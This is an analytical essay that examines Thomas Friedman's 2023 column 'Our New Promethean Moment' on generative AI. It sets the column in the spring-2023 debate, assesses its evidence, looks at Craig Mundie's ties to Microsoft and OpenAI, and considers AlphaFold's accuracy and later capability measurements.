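# Thomas Friedman's "Our New Promethean Moment": the 2023 column on generative AI

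## What does the column say?

"Our New Promethean Moment" is an opinion column on generative artificial intelligence that Thomas L. Friedman published in the New York Times on 21 March 2023. Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or other content on request. Friedman argues that these systems will force people to change almost everything they do, for better and for worse, and that governing them will take alliances much wider than any political party.

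Friedman has been a foreign affairs columnist at the paper since 1995 and has won three Pulitzer Prizes, two of them for reporting from Lebanon and Israel. He wrote the column in response to GPT-4, a large language model that the San Francisco company OpenAI released on 14 March, a week before the column appeared. Developers train such a model on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can then write, translate and answer questions. OpenAI reported in its announcement that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 per cent of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10 per cent. The company also warned that the model still made up facts, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "still flawed, still limited" in a tweet quoted by Fortune (2023). Craig Mundie, who retired from Microsoft in 2014 as chief research and strategy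 officer, according to Hachette Book Group's *Craig Mundie*, showed Friedman the model.

Other newspapers reprinted the column within days, some under new headlines. Two ran it in full, The Irish Times as *Everything, everywhere is going to change all at once* and the Star Tribune in Minneapolis as *I just saw AI magic, and it's the future* (2023). The Oman Observer kept the original headline, *Our new Promethean moment* (2023), but cut the list of earlier eras that explains it. The Oman Observer and the Deccan Herald also cut a passage about two witches that contains much of Friedman's warning. Jacobin's satirical reply, *ChatGPT Will Never Replace Thomas Friedman* (2023), misquotes the title as "Our Promethean Moment".

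### From a museum demonstration to a theory of government

Friedman tells a story and leaves the logic loose. Put as premises and a conclusion, it comes to this:

1. GPT-4 is a break with earlier software, not a better version of it.
2. Breaks of this size oblige people to change everything and not one thing.
3. This one is reaching into all of life and work, because AI now runs inside a whole cycle of technologies.
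4. AI can do enormous good.
5. AI can also do enormous harm.
6. Private companies are building it for profit, whereas governments built nuclear energy and the controls on it.
7. No single player can manage AI alone, and left-right politics is the wrong instrument.

Therefore business, government and many others must form "complex adaptive coalitions", and soon.

The claim about GPT-4 rests on one demonstration. Mundie was preparing to brief his fellow board members at Planet Word, a museum of language in Washington. Planet Word's *Ann B. Friedman* identifies the museum's founder as Friedman's wife. Before starting, Mundie told Friedman that GPT-4 was "mankind's greatest invention to date" and that such models would lead toward a form of artificial general intelligence, AI able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. He then asked GPT-4 to summarise the museum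 and its mission in 400 words, then in 200. He had it repeat the exercise in Arabic, in Mandarin, as a Shakespearean sonnet and as an alphabet poem. Each version took seconds. Friedman thought the first summary was perfect, decided that Mundie had undersold GPT-4, and "could barely sleep that night".

This demonstration shows only that a program could recast a short text in several forms and languages faster than any writer. It does not show that the program is "qualitatively different", in Mundie's phrase, much less that everything will change. Mundie chose the tasks, and Friedman does not mention whether anyone checked the Mandarin. Mundie is also the only person Friedman talks to in the column. Friedman's other sources are in print (the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, a Times colleague, Science News and a think-tank paper), and none of them is sceptical.

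Friedman then supplies the idea in the title. A Promethean moment, in his definition, is a time when new tools, ways of thinking or sources of energy go so far beyond what people had that "you can't just change one thing, you have to change everything". By everything he means creating, competing, collaborating, working, learning and governing, and also cheating, crime and war. He finds five earlier cases in the last 600 years: printing, the scientific revolution, the agricultural and industrial revolutions taken together, nuclear power, and personal computing with the internet. (A comma in the Deccan Herald turns the last of these into two.)

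Friedman defines a Promethean moment by its effects, and effects of that size take decades to show. Historians can say that printing changed how people learned and governed because they can look at the centuries after Gutenberg. Friedman applies the label to GPT-4 one week after its release, so calling the moment Promethean is a forecast and can't also be a reason to believe that forecast. His list of Promethean moments is also weak support, since he gives no rule for what belongs on it. It omits electricity but includes nuclear power, which changed war and diplomacy far more than it changed how anyone works or learns.

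Friedman was making this kind of historical comparison before GPT-4. In an earlier interview published by McKinsey, he told James Manyika, then chair of the firm's research institute, that "a Gutenberg moment" was "changing everything". At that time he was comparing the printing press to the internet, big data and AI together. By March 2023 he had placed the internet in the previous era and given AI an era of its own. A charitable reading is that he revised his periods because a stronger technology had arrived. Still, he had the historical frame before he saw GPT-4 demonstrated, and he fitted GPT-4 into it.

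Friedman attributes the new era to a "technology supercycle" rather than any single invention such as the steam engine. He describes it as a loop in which we are increasingly able to "sense, digitise, process, learn, share and act", with AI helping at more and more of the stages. His examples include fridges, smartphones, fighter jets and cars. In a car, sensors register the road, the readings become data, software processes the data and learns from them, networks pass the lessons to other machines, and the car brakes or steers. He calls the result "The Age of Acceleration, Amplification and Democratization", using "democratization" to refer to access rather than voting. He means that more people than ever have cheap tools that multiply their power, and that the multiplying is speeding up.

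The claim about the loop is more interesting than the one about GPT-4, but the column gives it less support. It mentions a handful of objects and has no figures on how far or how fast the loop has spread. The GPT-4 that Friedman saw took in and produced only text, without sensing or operating anything, so the evening that kept him awake is evidence for the middle of the loop and says little about the two ends. He also overstates the contrast with the past, since the scientific revolution and the internet, both on his own list, were not single inventions.

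The column gives figures only for AlphaFold, an AI system from Google's sister company DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Biologists want to know a protein's shape because it largely determines what the protein can do. Quoting Science News, Friedman compares the roughly 194,000 structures that scientists had worked out over decades of experiments with the more than 200 million predicted structures in AlphaFold's database in 2022. These predictions are the column's best evidence that AI can solve problems people had thought nearly hopeless, though a later section considers whether Friedman is right about what they show.

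They are evidence about AlphaFold, though, and the column is about GPT-4. Friedman connects the two through a 2021 paper in which the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, classed AlphaFold as a "meta technology", one that helps to find patterns useful in almost every discipline. He then writes, "ChatGPT is another such meta technology," but gives no reason for the claim. AlphaFold was built to predict protein shapes, and ChatGPT was built to continue text. Both might speed up discovery, but AlphaFold's success does not establish that ChatGPT will succeed too. Without that claim, the column offers little evidence that chatbots will transform science.

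Friedman says even less about AI's dangers than about its benefits. He calls AI "dual use", "a tool or a weapon", but while he works through one example of benefit, he gives none of harm, such as fraud, a cyberattack or a forged video. He only mentions earlier that cheating, crime and war will change. Most readers in 2023 would have accepted that AI could be dangerous without proof, but examples matter because his remedy has to cover both a swindler with a chatbot and an army with autonomous jets, which a society would guard against quite differently.

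Friedman introduces his remedy by comparing AI with nuclear energy, the last technology he considers as powerful. Governments developed nuclear energy and together built a system of controls to keep it from bad actors, "not perfectly but not bad", whereas companies are building AI for profit. He credits Mundie with the question of how anyone can govern a technology that is a possible weapon in every field while private firms control it and its power grows daily. Friedman's own answer is coalitions in which companies, governments, social entrepreneurs, educators, rival superpowers and moral philosophers work out together how to get the best from AI and "cushion the worst". He had used his term for these coalitions for years and explained it to the consultant Martin Reeves at Davos in 2020. Reeves published the conversation in *From Binary to Quantum—in Politics*.

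The column's case for coalitions is its least supported argument. The difference between governments and companies explains why there is a problem, but not why the solution must be a coalition. A reader who accepted every premise could just as easily conclude that governments should take charge of AI, as they once did with nuclear technology. Friedman rules this out only by asserting that no one player can fix the problem alone. He acknowledges that the worst great-power tensions since the Cold War and culture wars in nearly every democracy are obstacles. As a sign that people are not ready, he notes that Americans are arguing over banning books just as a machine arrives that can answer questions about virtually all of them. But the competing superpowers behind the tensions would also be members of the coalition, and he does not explain what would persuade them to cooperate.

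### Prometheus and Oz

The myth behind the title is darker than the column. In Hesiod's *Theogony*, the Titan Prometheus cheats Zeus over the portions of a sacrificed ox, Zeus in anger withholds fire from human beings, and Prometheus steals it back for them in a hollow fennel stalk. Zeus has him chained and sends an eagle to eat his liver, which grows back every night, until Heracles kills the bird. Zeus also punishes human beings, who had no part in the theft, by sending them the first woman, whom Hesiod, in a notoriously misogynistic passage, treats as the beginning of their troubles. In Hesiod's other telling, in *Works and Days*, Zeus warns Prometheus that the stolen fire will be "a great plague to you yourself and to men that shall be".

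The column contains almost none of the Prometheus myth. Friedman uses the adjective "Promethean" four times but never mentions Prometheus, fire, the theft or the punishment. He uses the word to mean little more than "epoch-making", and he comes closest to the story in his definition, with the phrase about energy sources. This is a missed chance, because when he turns to dual use he is trying to describe a gift that brings its own penalty, as fire does in the myth.

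Friedman compares the arrival of AI to the tornado in *The Wizard of Oz*, the 1939 film in which a girl named Dorothy and her dog Toto are carried from black-and-white Kansas into a land in full colour. ChatGPT, Google's chatbot Bard and AlphaFold may turn out to be the good witch or the bad witch, "both struggling for her soul". He returns to Toto and Kansas in the last line. Hostile readers noticed how prominent the film was in the column, which Jacobin called "a sprawling free jazz riff about artificial intelligence and The Wizard of Oz".

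The choice of image affects the argument. Prometheus decided to steal fire, so one can ask whether he should have, but nobody decides to have a tornado. With a storm as his image, Friedman asks how people can prepare and what they should do once they land. He never asks whether anyone ought to build these systems more slowly or not at all. Yet he points out later in the column that companies are building them for profit, and the people who run companies do make decisions. The witches are also an awkward fit, because a witch has purposes of her own, while a tool or weapon serves the purposes of whoever holds it.

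### What is missing

On that last difference, Friedman implicitly treats AI as a tool. All the danger he describes comes from people, and he never considers that an AI system might act against its makers' wishes, although this was no longer a fringe worry. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had engaged more than 50 outside experts to try to make it misbehave. Its list of their fields began with the risks of AI alignment, the problem of getting systems to do what their makers intend.

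The column also contains no concrete measures like that exercise. Friedman names no current or draft law and no regulator, and he proposes no test that a model should pass before release. He admires nuclear controls but names no treaty or inspectorate. He does not mention the model's habit of inventing facts, which OpenAI had put first in its list of limitations and which bears directly on a summary that Friedman calls perfect. He says the change will be faster than almost anyone expected, but he does not say what will have happened by any given date, which makes the column hard to confirm or refute.

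Although people often associate the word "trust" with the column, it does not appear in either of the full reprints. The theme comes from Friedman's other work. In a dialogue published by China-US Focus as *The World is Faster, Deeper, More Fused, Open and Fragile* (2021), he told the Chinese policy analyst Wang Huiyao that their two countries had a "core trust problem", which began to matter once China was selling America products as sensitive as 5G networks. In the March 2023 column, he asked both countries to join a coalition on AI but did not mention that problem.

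## Where did the column stand in the debate of spring 2023?

Friedman joined an argument that was nearly a month old. On 24 February, the Wall Street Journal published *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, in which Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher (2023) called generative AI the biggest philosophical and practical challenge since the Enlightenment began. Henry Kissinger was a former US secretary of state, Eric Schmidt had run Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher was a dean at MIT.

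The New York Times then published at least five opinion pieces on the subject between 8 and 24 March, Friedman's among them. The linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the technology executive Jeffrey Watumull put the sceptical case first. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), they denied that artificial general intelligence was dawning and called programs like ChatGPT trivial beside the human mind. Four days later the columnist Ezra Klein took the opposite view in *This Changes Everything* (2023), where he thought that people could no longer foresee the world 10 or 20 years ahead. Kevin Roose, another Times columnist, tried GPT-4 on the day of its release and concluded in *GPT-4 Is Exciting and Scary* (2023) that readers should perhaps feel both excited and scared.

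On 21 March, the day Friedman's column appeared, Prakash (2023) reported on a long essay by Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates in *Bill Gates says the 'age of A.I. has begun'*. In the essay, *The Age of AI has Begun*, Gates ranked AI with the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told a developers' conference the same day that this was "the iPhone moment of AI", according to BigDATAwire's *Bill Gates Says the Age of AI Has Begun* (2023). On 24 March, the historian Harari and the technology critics Harris and Raskin warned in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023) that AI had gained command of language, and with it of human culture.

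The open letter asking for a six-month pause is harder to date. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March but seems to have become public a week later. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) gives 29 March as the day Bengio, the Montreal institute's founder, signed. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in TIME that same day with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), where he described the letter as "published today".

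| 2023 | Writer | Main danger | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Kissinger and colleagues | People defer to answers that nobody can explain | Teach people to challenge AI; rely on cultural norms more than law |
| 8 March | Chomsky and colleagues | A false idea of language and knowledge debases science and ethics | No policy |
| 12 March | Klein | Companies race to build systems they do not understand | Adapt faster, or agree on an enforceable slowdown |
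| 21 March | Gates | People misuse AI, and its benefits miss the poor | Governments work with companies; public and charitable money helps the poor |
| 21 March | Friedman | People use the tool as a weapon | Complex adaptive coalitions |
| 24 March | Harari and colleagues | AI's command of language breaks democratic debate | Buy time to reform institutions |
| 22 or 29 March | Future of Life Institute | Propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control | Pause for at least six months, then regulate |
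| 29 March | Yudkowsky | Superhuman AI kills everyone | Stop large training runs worldwide, indefinitely |

### A shared sense of scale

Others also thought the change was enormous. Kissinger and his co-authors compared it to printing, the first era on Friedman's list. Klein's headline is close to what Mundie told Friedman before the demonstration, that "this is going to change everything about how we do everything". Klein also quoted Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, who in 2018 had called AI more profound than "electricity or fire". Gates and Huang were more modest and compared AI only with earlier products of their own industry. Friedman went further by setting it in 600 years of history, but Klein had made a claim of that size in the Times nine days earlier.

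Some of the others had better evidence for it. In mid-2022 Gates challenged OpenAI to train a model that could pass an Advanced Placement biology exam, a college-level test for American school pupils, without specific training on its questions. He expected this to take two or three years. By September the model had answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, and an outside expert gave the whole exam the highest mark. Gates was hardly neutral, since Microsoft was backing OpenAI, but he had chosen a test with right answers and an outside marker.

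In their Wall Street Journal essay, Kissinger and his colleagues describe a simpler test. They asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology, a subject he knew perfectly, and it returned one real title with the wrong date and five convincing but invented ones. They were using a model older than GPT-4, but Friedman would still have learned more from a similar check of the museum summary than he did from the Shakespearean sonnet.

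Friedman also never explains why GPT-4 should be a break with earlier software. The New Atlantis' *Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal* addresses that question, beginning with the decades of justified disappointment in AI. Its author, a former engineer on an older AI project, calls this the "man-behind-the-curtain effect", because a closer look at each marvel tended to reveal a great deal of hidden human labour. The essay then gives reasons for thinking that language models are different. Earlier systems were specialists, and no small adjustment would turn a self-driving car's software into an air-traffic controller, whereas a single language model will attempt almost anything. Language models also cope with what people leave unsaid. Given the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet", ChatGPT can usually work out that "it" refers to the raincoat. By this reasoning,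 Mundie's demonstration has some value because a single program performed all the feats, even though each was small.

Friedman's column would not have persuaded Chomsky and colleagues, who distinguish prediction from explanation. A program may learn to predict that a dropped apple will fall, they argue, but a thinking person can also explain that it would not have fallen without gravity. They add that a system able to absorb any pattern can learn that the earth is flat as easily as that it is round. Thirteen days later, Friedman wrote that he had lost a night's sleep partly over an alphabet poem, but Chomsky and colleagues had already listed "suggesting rhymes for light verse" among the few narrow uses they granted such programs.

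If Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull were right in "The False Promise of ChatGPT", Mundie's forecast of artificial general intelligence was doubtful. Friedman's main claim could still hold, because a technology can reorganise work and government without understanding anything, as the printing press did. They suggested that a program might misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", but did not report testing this.

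### Misuse or loss of control

Gates and Friedman both warned that people could use AI to do harm. Gates also asked whether AI might run out of control, and judged that problem "no more urgent" than it was before the recent advances. Friedman offered no judgement on that question.

Friedman had reason to address the risk of human extinction. Klein had reported a 2022 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 10 per cent chance that people would fail to control advanced AI and so suffer extinction or something close to it. Harari and colleagues opened with a similar figure and asked whether anyone would board an aeroplane if half its engineers saw a 10 per cent chance of a fatal crash. Giansiracusa (2023) objected the next day that engineers base estimates of flight safety on well-understood physics and data, while estimates of an AI apocalypse are "just made-up numbers". The criticism weakens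 the analogy, but it leaves the risk unknown and does not show that it is small.

Harari and his co-authors feared that AI could do harm without a malicious user or a rebellious machine. They argued that law, money, religion and politics all depend on language, so a system that produces language more persuasively than people do can reshape what people believe. They regarded social media as a first, crude case, in which software only chose among posts that people had written and still helped to polarise voters. Friedman's own anecdote touches on this subject. Mundie's museum briefing was to cover what ChatGPT would do to "words, language and innovation", but Friedman never returns to the topic.

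Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher also give reason to qualify the word "democratization" in Friedman's name for the era. They put the cost of training the biggest models at more than $1 billion each and expected few organisations to build them. Those few would therefore control the technology even as more people used it. Friedman touches on this when he worries about private companies, but he does not connect it with the cheap tools he celebrates.

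### Coalition or pause

The Future of Life Institute letter asked every AI laboratory for a public, verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. If the laboratories refused, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, marks to identify AI-made content, and liability for harm. Business Insider counted 1,125 early signatures, including Elon Musk's and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's, and the institute has since listed 31,810.

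The letter apparently came out after the column, so Friedman's silence about a pause doesn't show what he thought of the idea. But Klein had already written that people must either adapt much faster or make a collective, enforceable decision to slow AI down. Of these two options, Friedman discusses only the first.

The proposed pause and Friedman's coalition are largely compatible. A pause that included "all key actors" would need something like his coalition to arrange it, and the coalition, which would need something to decide, could take up the pause. The pause would be easier to verify. An auditor could find out whether a laboratory had stopped a training run, but it is unclear what would count as evidence that a complex adaptive coalition existed.

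Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite halt with no exemption for armies or governments, and he was willing to have states bomb a data centre that broke the ban. Few readers will want that, but he did at least address enforcement.

International rivalry is a problem for all these schemes. Fortune (2023) reported on 8 May that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and others thought the dangers might be impossible to solve, because the United States and China were already competing. Friedman includes "competing superpowers" on his list of members but doesn't discuss their rivalry further. Harari and his co-authors attempted an answer, arguing that reckless deployment could itself be the reason the West lost to China. They were no more exact than Friedman on domestic policy, and Mollman (2023), in *A.I. is 'seizing the master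 key of civilization'*, noted that they had no specific ideas for regulation. Vagueness about remedies was common that spring, so it would be unfair to fault Friedman alone for it.

The coalition follows only weakly from Friedman's premises. The Silicon Valley entrepreneur Steve Blank shared most of them in *Playing With Fire*, written two weeks after the column, but concluded that a six-month pause was reasonable. He too compared GPT-4 with nuclear weapons and worried that companies were developing AI for profit. His precedent for a pause was from 1974, when molecular biologists asked colleagues to suspend some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California set levels of laboratory containment and listed experiments that nobody should do.

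Asilomar is also a fair example of people outside party politics agreeing on how to handle a dangerous technology, and it would have strengthened Friedman's column. But Blank conceded that the biologists, unlike the AI companies, had no profit motive to carry on.

### Reprints and replies

The best evidence of the column's reach is how quickly other papers reprinted it, the Oman Observer within a day. Editors evidently thought their readers would want it, though reprinting a famous columnist does not necessarily mean being persuaded by him. One history blogger wrote in *The op-ed page and its discontents* (2022) that Friedman had less influence than twenty years earlier. Neither the reprints nor the overlap with Gates and Blank, who do not mention Friedman, can establish whether any official or company acted on the column.

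Jacobin responded with parody. The opening praises Friedman in deliberately mangled metaphors ("too many cooks trying to break the camel's back") and mocks his habit of building columns on conversations. Most of this concerns style, but the piece also remarks that Friedman's perennial "Big Idea" is of profound, vaguely defined changes that arrive ever faster and require people to transcend the old formulas. That is a fair description, and his earlier talk of "a Gutenberg moment" supports it. A reader learns little about chatbots from a theory that fits the internet, big data and chatbots equally well. Even so, a writer who announces a revolution every few years may be right about one of them, and the parody cannot show whether generative AI is that one.

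Critics ridiculed other eminent writers as well as Friedman. Gizmodo called Kissinger and his co-authors "The AI Stooges" and pointed out that ChatGPT could not manage elementary arithmetic. Giansiracusa's reply to Harari's essay was more technical, perhaps because the essay rested on a statistic that a critic could dispute. Friedman's central claims gave critics much less to dispute in this way.

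The environmental writer Bill McKibben engaged with the column's substance in *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*, written on the day the pause letter began to circulate. He called most commentary on AI "glib", citing Friedman's "Promethean" and "a tool or a weapon" as his example, and asked why people need more intelligence at all. He accepted that some patients would die waiting for drugs if scientists took another generation or two to work out the structures of proteins, but he thought the delay was worth it to avoid a risk of extinction. On climate change, he argued that engineers had already made solar and wind power cheap, but people lacked the compassion to install them quickly.

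McKibben challenges two of the benefits Friedman lists, in biology and climate, and Friedman's assumption that the technology is coming whatever anyone decides. McKibben replies that people have chosen restraint before, with nuclear and biological weapons and "designer babies".

His own case has weaknesses. He writes that ten per cent of AI's inventors think it might wipe out humanity, but in Klein's column ten per cent is the probability that the median expert gave. He guesses that GPT-4's Mandarin was mediocre, with no more evidence than Friedman had for being impressed by it. He also says little about the harm that delay could do. Gates, writing a week earlier, noted that 5 million children under five die every year, nearly all of them in poor countries and from preventable causes. If AI could save even a small share of them, waiting a generation would be a terrible choice, though neither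 Gates nor Friedman had yet shown that it could.

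## Was Friedman right that AI would change everything?

Friedman's evidence in March 2023 was mostly GPT-4's alphabet poem about Planet Word, in which successive lines began with A, B, C and so on. He quoted six lines and saw "stunning creativity" in them.

### The poem

The task does test a language model, which writes from left to right, a fragment at a time, and so has to keep its place in the alphabet over 26 lines while staying on the subject and, here, rhyming. Anyone can check the letters, but the rule binds only the first word of each line, and OpenAI had demonstrated stricter versions at the launch. Crouse's (2023) *OpenAI debuts GPT-4 after year of training on Azure supercomputer* reports that the company asked for the plot of Cinderella in one sentence whose words began with successive letters from A to Z. Semafor's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 demo shows it can do some truly impressive things*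 describes a similar demonstration, in which the model condensed a blog post into a sentence whose words all began with A, then did the same with G and with Q. Mundie, who had tested GPT-4 before its release, was showing Friedman the kind of task that OpenAI already knew the model did well.

Each of the six lines starts with the right letter. "Grand" rhymes with "understand" and "embrace" with "grace", but "tell" and "quill" only nearly rhyme. Apart from the museum's name and city, the lines could describe almost any library.

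The line "Curious minds Planet flock to Word's embrace" is garbled. The same words appear in the reprints of Friedman's column in The Irish Times, the Star Tribune and the Deccan Herald, so the error probably came from the New York Times text or from GPT-4 itself. An editing slip seems likelier, since moving a single word repairs the line, but the reprints aren't enough to confirm this, and it would be unfair to count the error against GPT-4.

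The museum poem, which Friedman took to be original, looks like GPT-4's default style when compared with thousands of other poems. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, by Walsh, Preus and Gronski, compared 5,760 poems that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in 24 forms with about 3,700 by human poets. GPT-4 followed many formal rules well. Its sonnets almost always stopped at 14 lines, while some of GPT-3.5's ran to 55, so Mundie had reason to see an advance. But both models often defaulted to rhyme, iambic rhythm, four-line stanzas, "we" and "us", and a few recurring words, including "embrace". When asked for a limerick about social commentary, for example, GPT-4 wrote five rhymed quatrains. The museum poem has a rhyme, an "us" and an "embrace" within three lines.

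Edwards (2023), a poet who replied to the column that August, called such verse "an unusually impressive party trick". Ordinary readers may think better of it. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, discusses experiments by Porter and Machery in which people did slightly worse than chance at telling ChatGPT's poems from those of famous poets, and liked ChatGPT's better. Davis himself thinks the poems are bad, as his title shows. If he is right, a reader's delight, which is all Friedman reported, is a poor measure of their quality.

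To call GPT-4 a historical turning point, Friedman needed to know how often it failed, at what kinds of work, and whether people would reorganise that work around it. Mundie's demonstration showed none of this, and a better poem would not have helped much. Fortune's *GPT-4 debuts and Google beats Microsoft in race to add generative A.I* (2023) reported OpenAI's warning that people might become complacent about checking GPT-4's output because it invented facts less often than earlier models. That warning is relevant to the museum summary.

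### Mundie's ties

The column disclosed Mundie's past at Microsoft, his early access to GPT-4 and his seat on the museum's board, but not that Microsoft was financing OpenAI. The financing was already public knowledge. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) had described OpenAI's "billions from Microsoft" two months earlier.

Mundie's other ties appear only in later documents. An undated article in Worth, promoting a conference in 2023, said that he still advised Microsoft and had "played a role facilitating agreement with OpenAI". Worth doesn't date this role, but it probably came before the column, since Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and made its largest commitment up to then in January 2023. Friedman wrote in October 2024 that Mundie "still advises the company", in a column excerpted in Currier's *A Harris Presidency Is the Only Way to Stay Ahead of A.I.* (2024). A month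 later, Planet Word's event notice *Genesis* (2024) called him an adviser to OpenAI. Stanford University's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization*, announcing a talk in January 2026, again said he was advising Microsoft.

The word "former" suggested more distance than Mundie may have had, and one sentence about Microsoft's investment would have let readers judge for themselves. None of this shows that Mundie slanted his opinion, or that either company was paying him the week he showed Friedman GPT-4.

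Friedman has called Mundie his "go-to person on computing since 2004". A hostile 2026 blog post, flyingpenguin's *Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie*, accuses Friedman of outsourcing "his entire understanding of technology to a single person". This is an exaggeration, since he also consults executives at Applied Materials, which makes chip-making equipment. The post's long list of Mundie's failed products, including Windows CE and WebTV, is weak evidence about language models. Its better argument is that a columnist who needs a tutor can't tell when the tutor is wrong. The usual remedy is to consult a second expert who disagrees, but the 2023 column doesn't include one.

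### Turning points since Gutenberg

Friedman had announced turning points before. In December 2016, promoting his book *Thank You for Being Late*, he said that humans had reached "the greatest technological inflection point since Gutenberg", according to Claremont Graduate University's *New York Times’ Thomas Friedman Speaks at CGU* (2016). At a San Francisco event that VentureBeat covered, he dated the change to 2007, the year of the first iPhone. His evidence included the cost of sequencing a human genome, which fell from $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,200 in 2015. He also told McKinsey that this was "a Gutenberg moment", but admitted the phrase was "such a cliché".

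Friedman was still saying that AI would change everything two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *A conversation with Thomas Friedman about AI*, published on 15 November 2022, James Manyika, who had by then moved from McKinsey to Google, wrote that the two men considered the present "an inflection point akin to the printing press or the industrial revolution" (Manyika, 2022).

The repetition makes the 2023 announcement weaker evidence of a turning point, but the claim could still be true. The year 2007 could have been the biggest turning point since Gutenberg, and 2023 an even bigger one.

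Friedman could answer that his thesis has always been about acceleration. In it, computing and connection keep getting cheaper, each wave gives individuals more power than the last, and institutions fall further behind. The 2016 talks already contain much of this, including the fear that one person will eventually be able to "kill all of us". But steady acceleration is hard to reconcile with a Promethean moment. If change has been speeding up since 2007, GPT-4 continues that trend, but Friedman also needs it to be a break that gives AI its own era, and he never chooses between the two.

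Friedman also recognised generative AI as a turning point in one evening, whereas he recognised the turning point of 2007 years late, when he could already see its results. He told the San Francisco audience that he had missed much of what happened that year because of the financial crisis that followed.

In November 2025 Friedman proposed a new name for the era, "the Polycene", in his column "Welcome to Our New Era. What Do We Call It?", which Newser's *Welcome to Our New Era* (2025) summarised on 10 November. Mundie had made up the word in conversation from the Greek for "many". The column is almost certainly the op-ed that he and Friedman discussed at Stanford on 20 January 2026, when, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026), they explained why they thought humanity had entered a new era of civilisation. In the full text, reposted in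 TEW List's *What do we call our current era?*, Friedman says that until the past few years he had never asked himself what to call the era he was living in. But the subtitle of his 2016 book had used the name "the Age of Accelerations", and the Promethean column had supplied a longer one.

Friedman gives AI a smaller part in the Polycene than he gave it in 2023. It now appears alongside climate change, migration, shifting alliances and supply chains, all of which he describes as moving from "binary" to "poly". He misapplies this pattern to computers. He writes that chips have evolved "from binary to poly" because they once worked through 0s and 1s serially and now handle thousands of tasks in parallel. But parallel chips still compute in 0s and 1s. Friedman has confused how a chip represents numbers with how many calculations it does at once.

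### AlphaFold and the Nobel Prize

The column's passage on proteins has aged better, although it compares experimental structures with predicted ones. Scientists obtained many of the 194,000 experimental structures by X-ray crystallography, which works out the positions of a protein's atoms from the way its crystals scatter X-rays. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the experimental structures, so the "slow-going experiments" made the fast predictions possible. Most of the 200 million predictions are for proteins from species other than humans. Humans have only about 20,000 genes for proteins, so the total is an odd measure of progress in understanding "the human body".

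In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023), Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues tested how far AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure can replace experiments. They measured how well its models fitted 102 high-quality density maps, which show where the electrons in a crystal lie. The average correlation was 0.56, against 0.86 for the experimental models deposited in the Protein Data Bank. In a wider set of 215 structures, the typical prediction differed from the deposited model by 1.0 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), while two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals typically differ by 0.6.

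AlphaFold usually gets a protein's overall shape nearly right but gets some details wrong. At least 7 per cent of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from a protein's backbone, contradicted the experimental data, compared with 2 per cent between pairs of experiments. AlphaFold attaches a confidence score to each part of a prediction, but a tenth of the parts with the highest scores were still more than 2 ångströms out. Only 36 per cent of the building blocks in human proteins get a score that high, partly because many stretches of protein have no fixed shape.

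Whether AlphaFold's errors matter depends on the biologist's question. Someone tracing how two distantly related proteins evolved can ignore an error of one ångström. But a chemist designing a drug needs the exact shape of the pocket where the drug will bind, and the 2023 version of AlphaFold did not account for bound molecules. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, does predict them. Terwilliger and his colleagues recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses".

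The predictions also speed up the experiments. X-ray data lack part of the information needed to reconstruct a protein's structure, so crystallographers often start from the known structure of a similar protein. *AlphaFold two years on*, a 2024 review, describes cases in which an AlphaFold prediction worked as the starting point after every model from the Protein Data Bank had failed.

Friedman had joked that for a human the achievement "would be worthy of a Nobel Prize. Maybe two." In October 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer. Friedman was right that the work was important, but he described it loosely, since AlphaFold predicts a protein's finished shape without explaining how the chain folds into it. The prize is not evidence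 for his claim that ChatGPT was "another such meta technology", though support for that claim came later from mathematics.

### What had changed by late 2026

Friedman wrote that the new tools were reaching more and more people "all at once". Even if he is right about what AI can do, he could be wrong about how quickly it will change people's lives.

AI's abilities have advanced far beyond the evidence in Friedman's column. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months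 on its largely software tasks.

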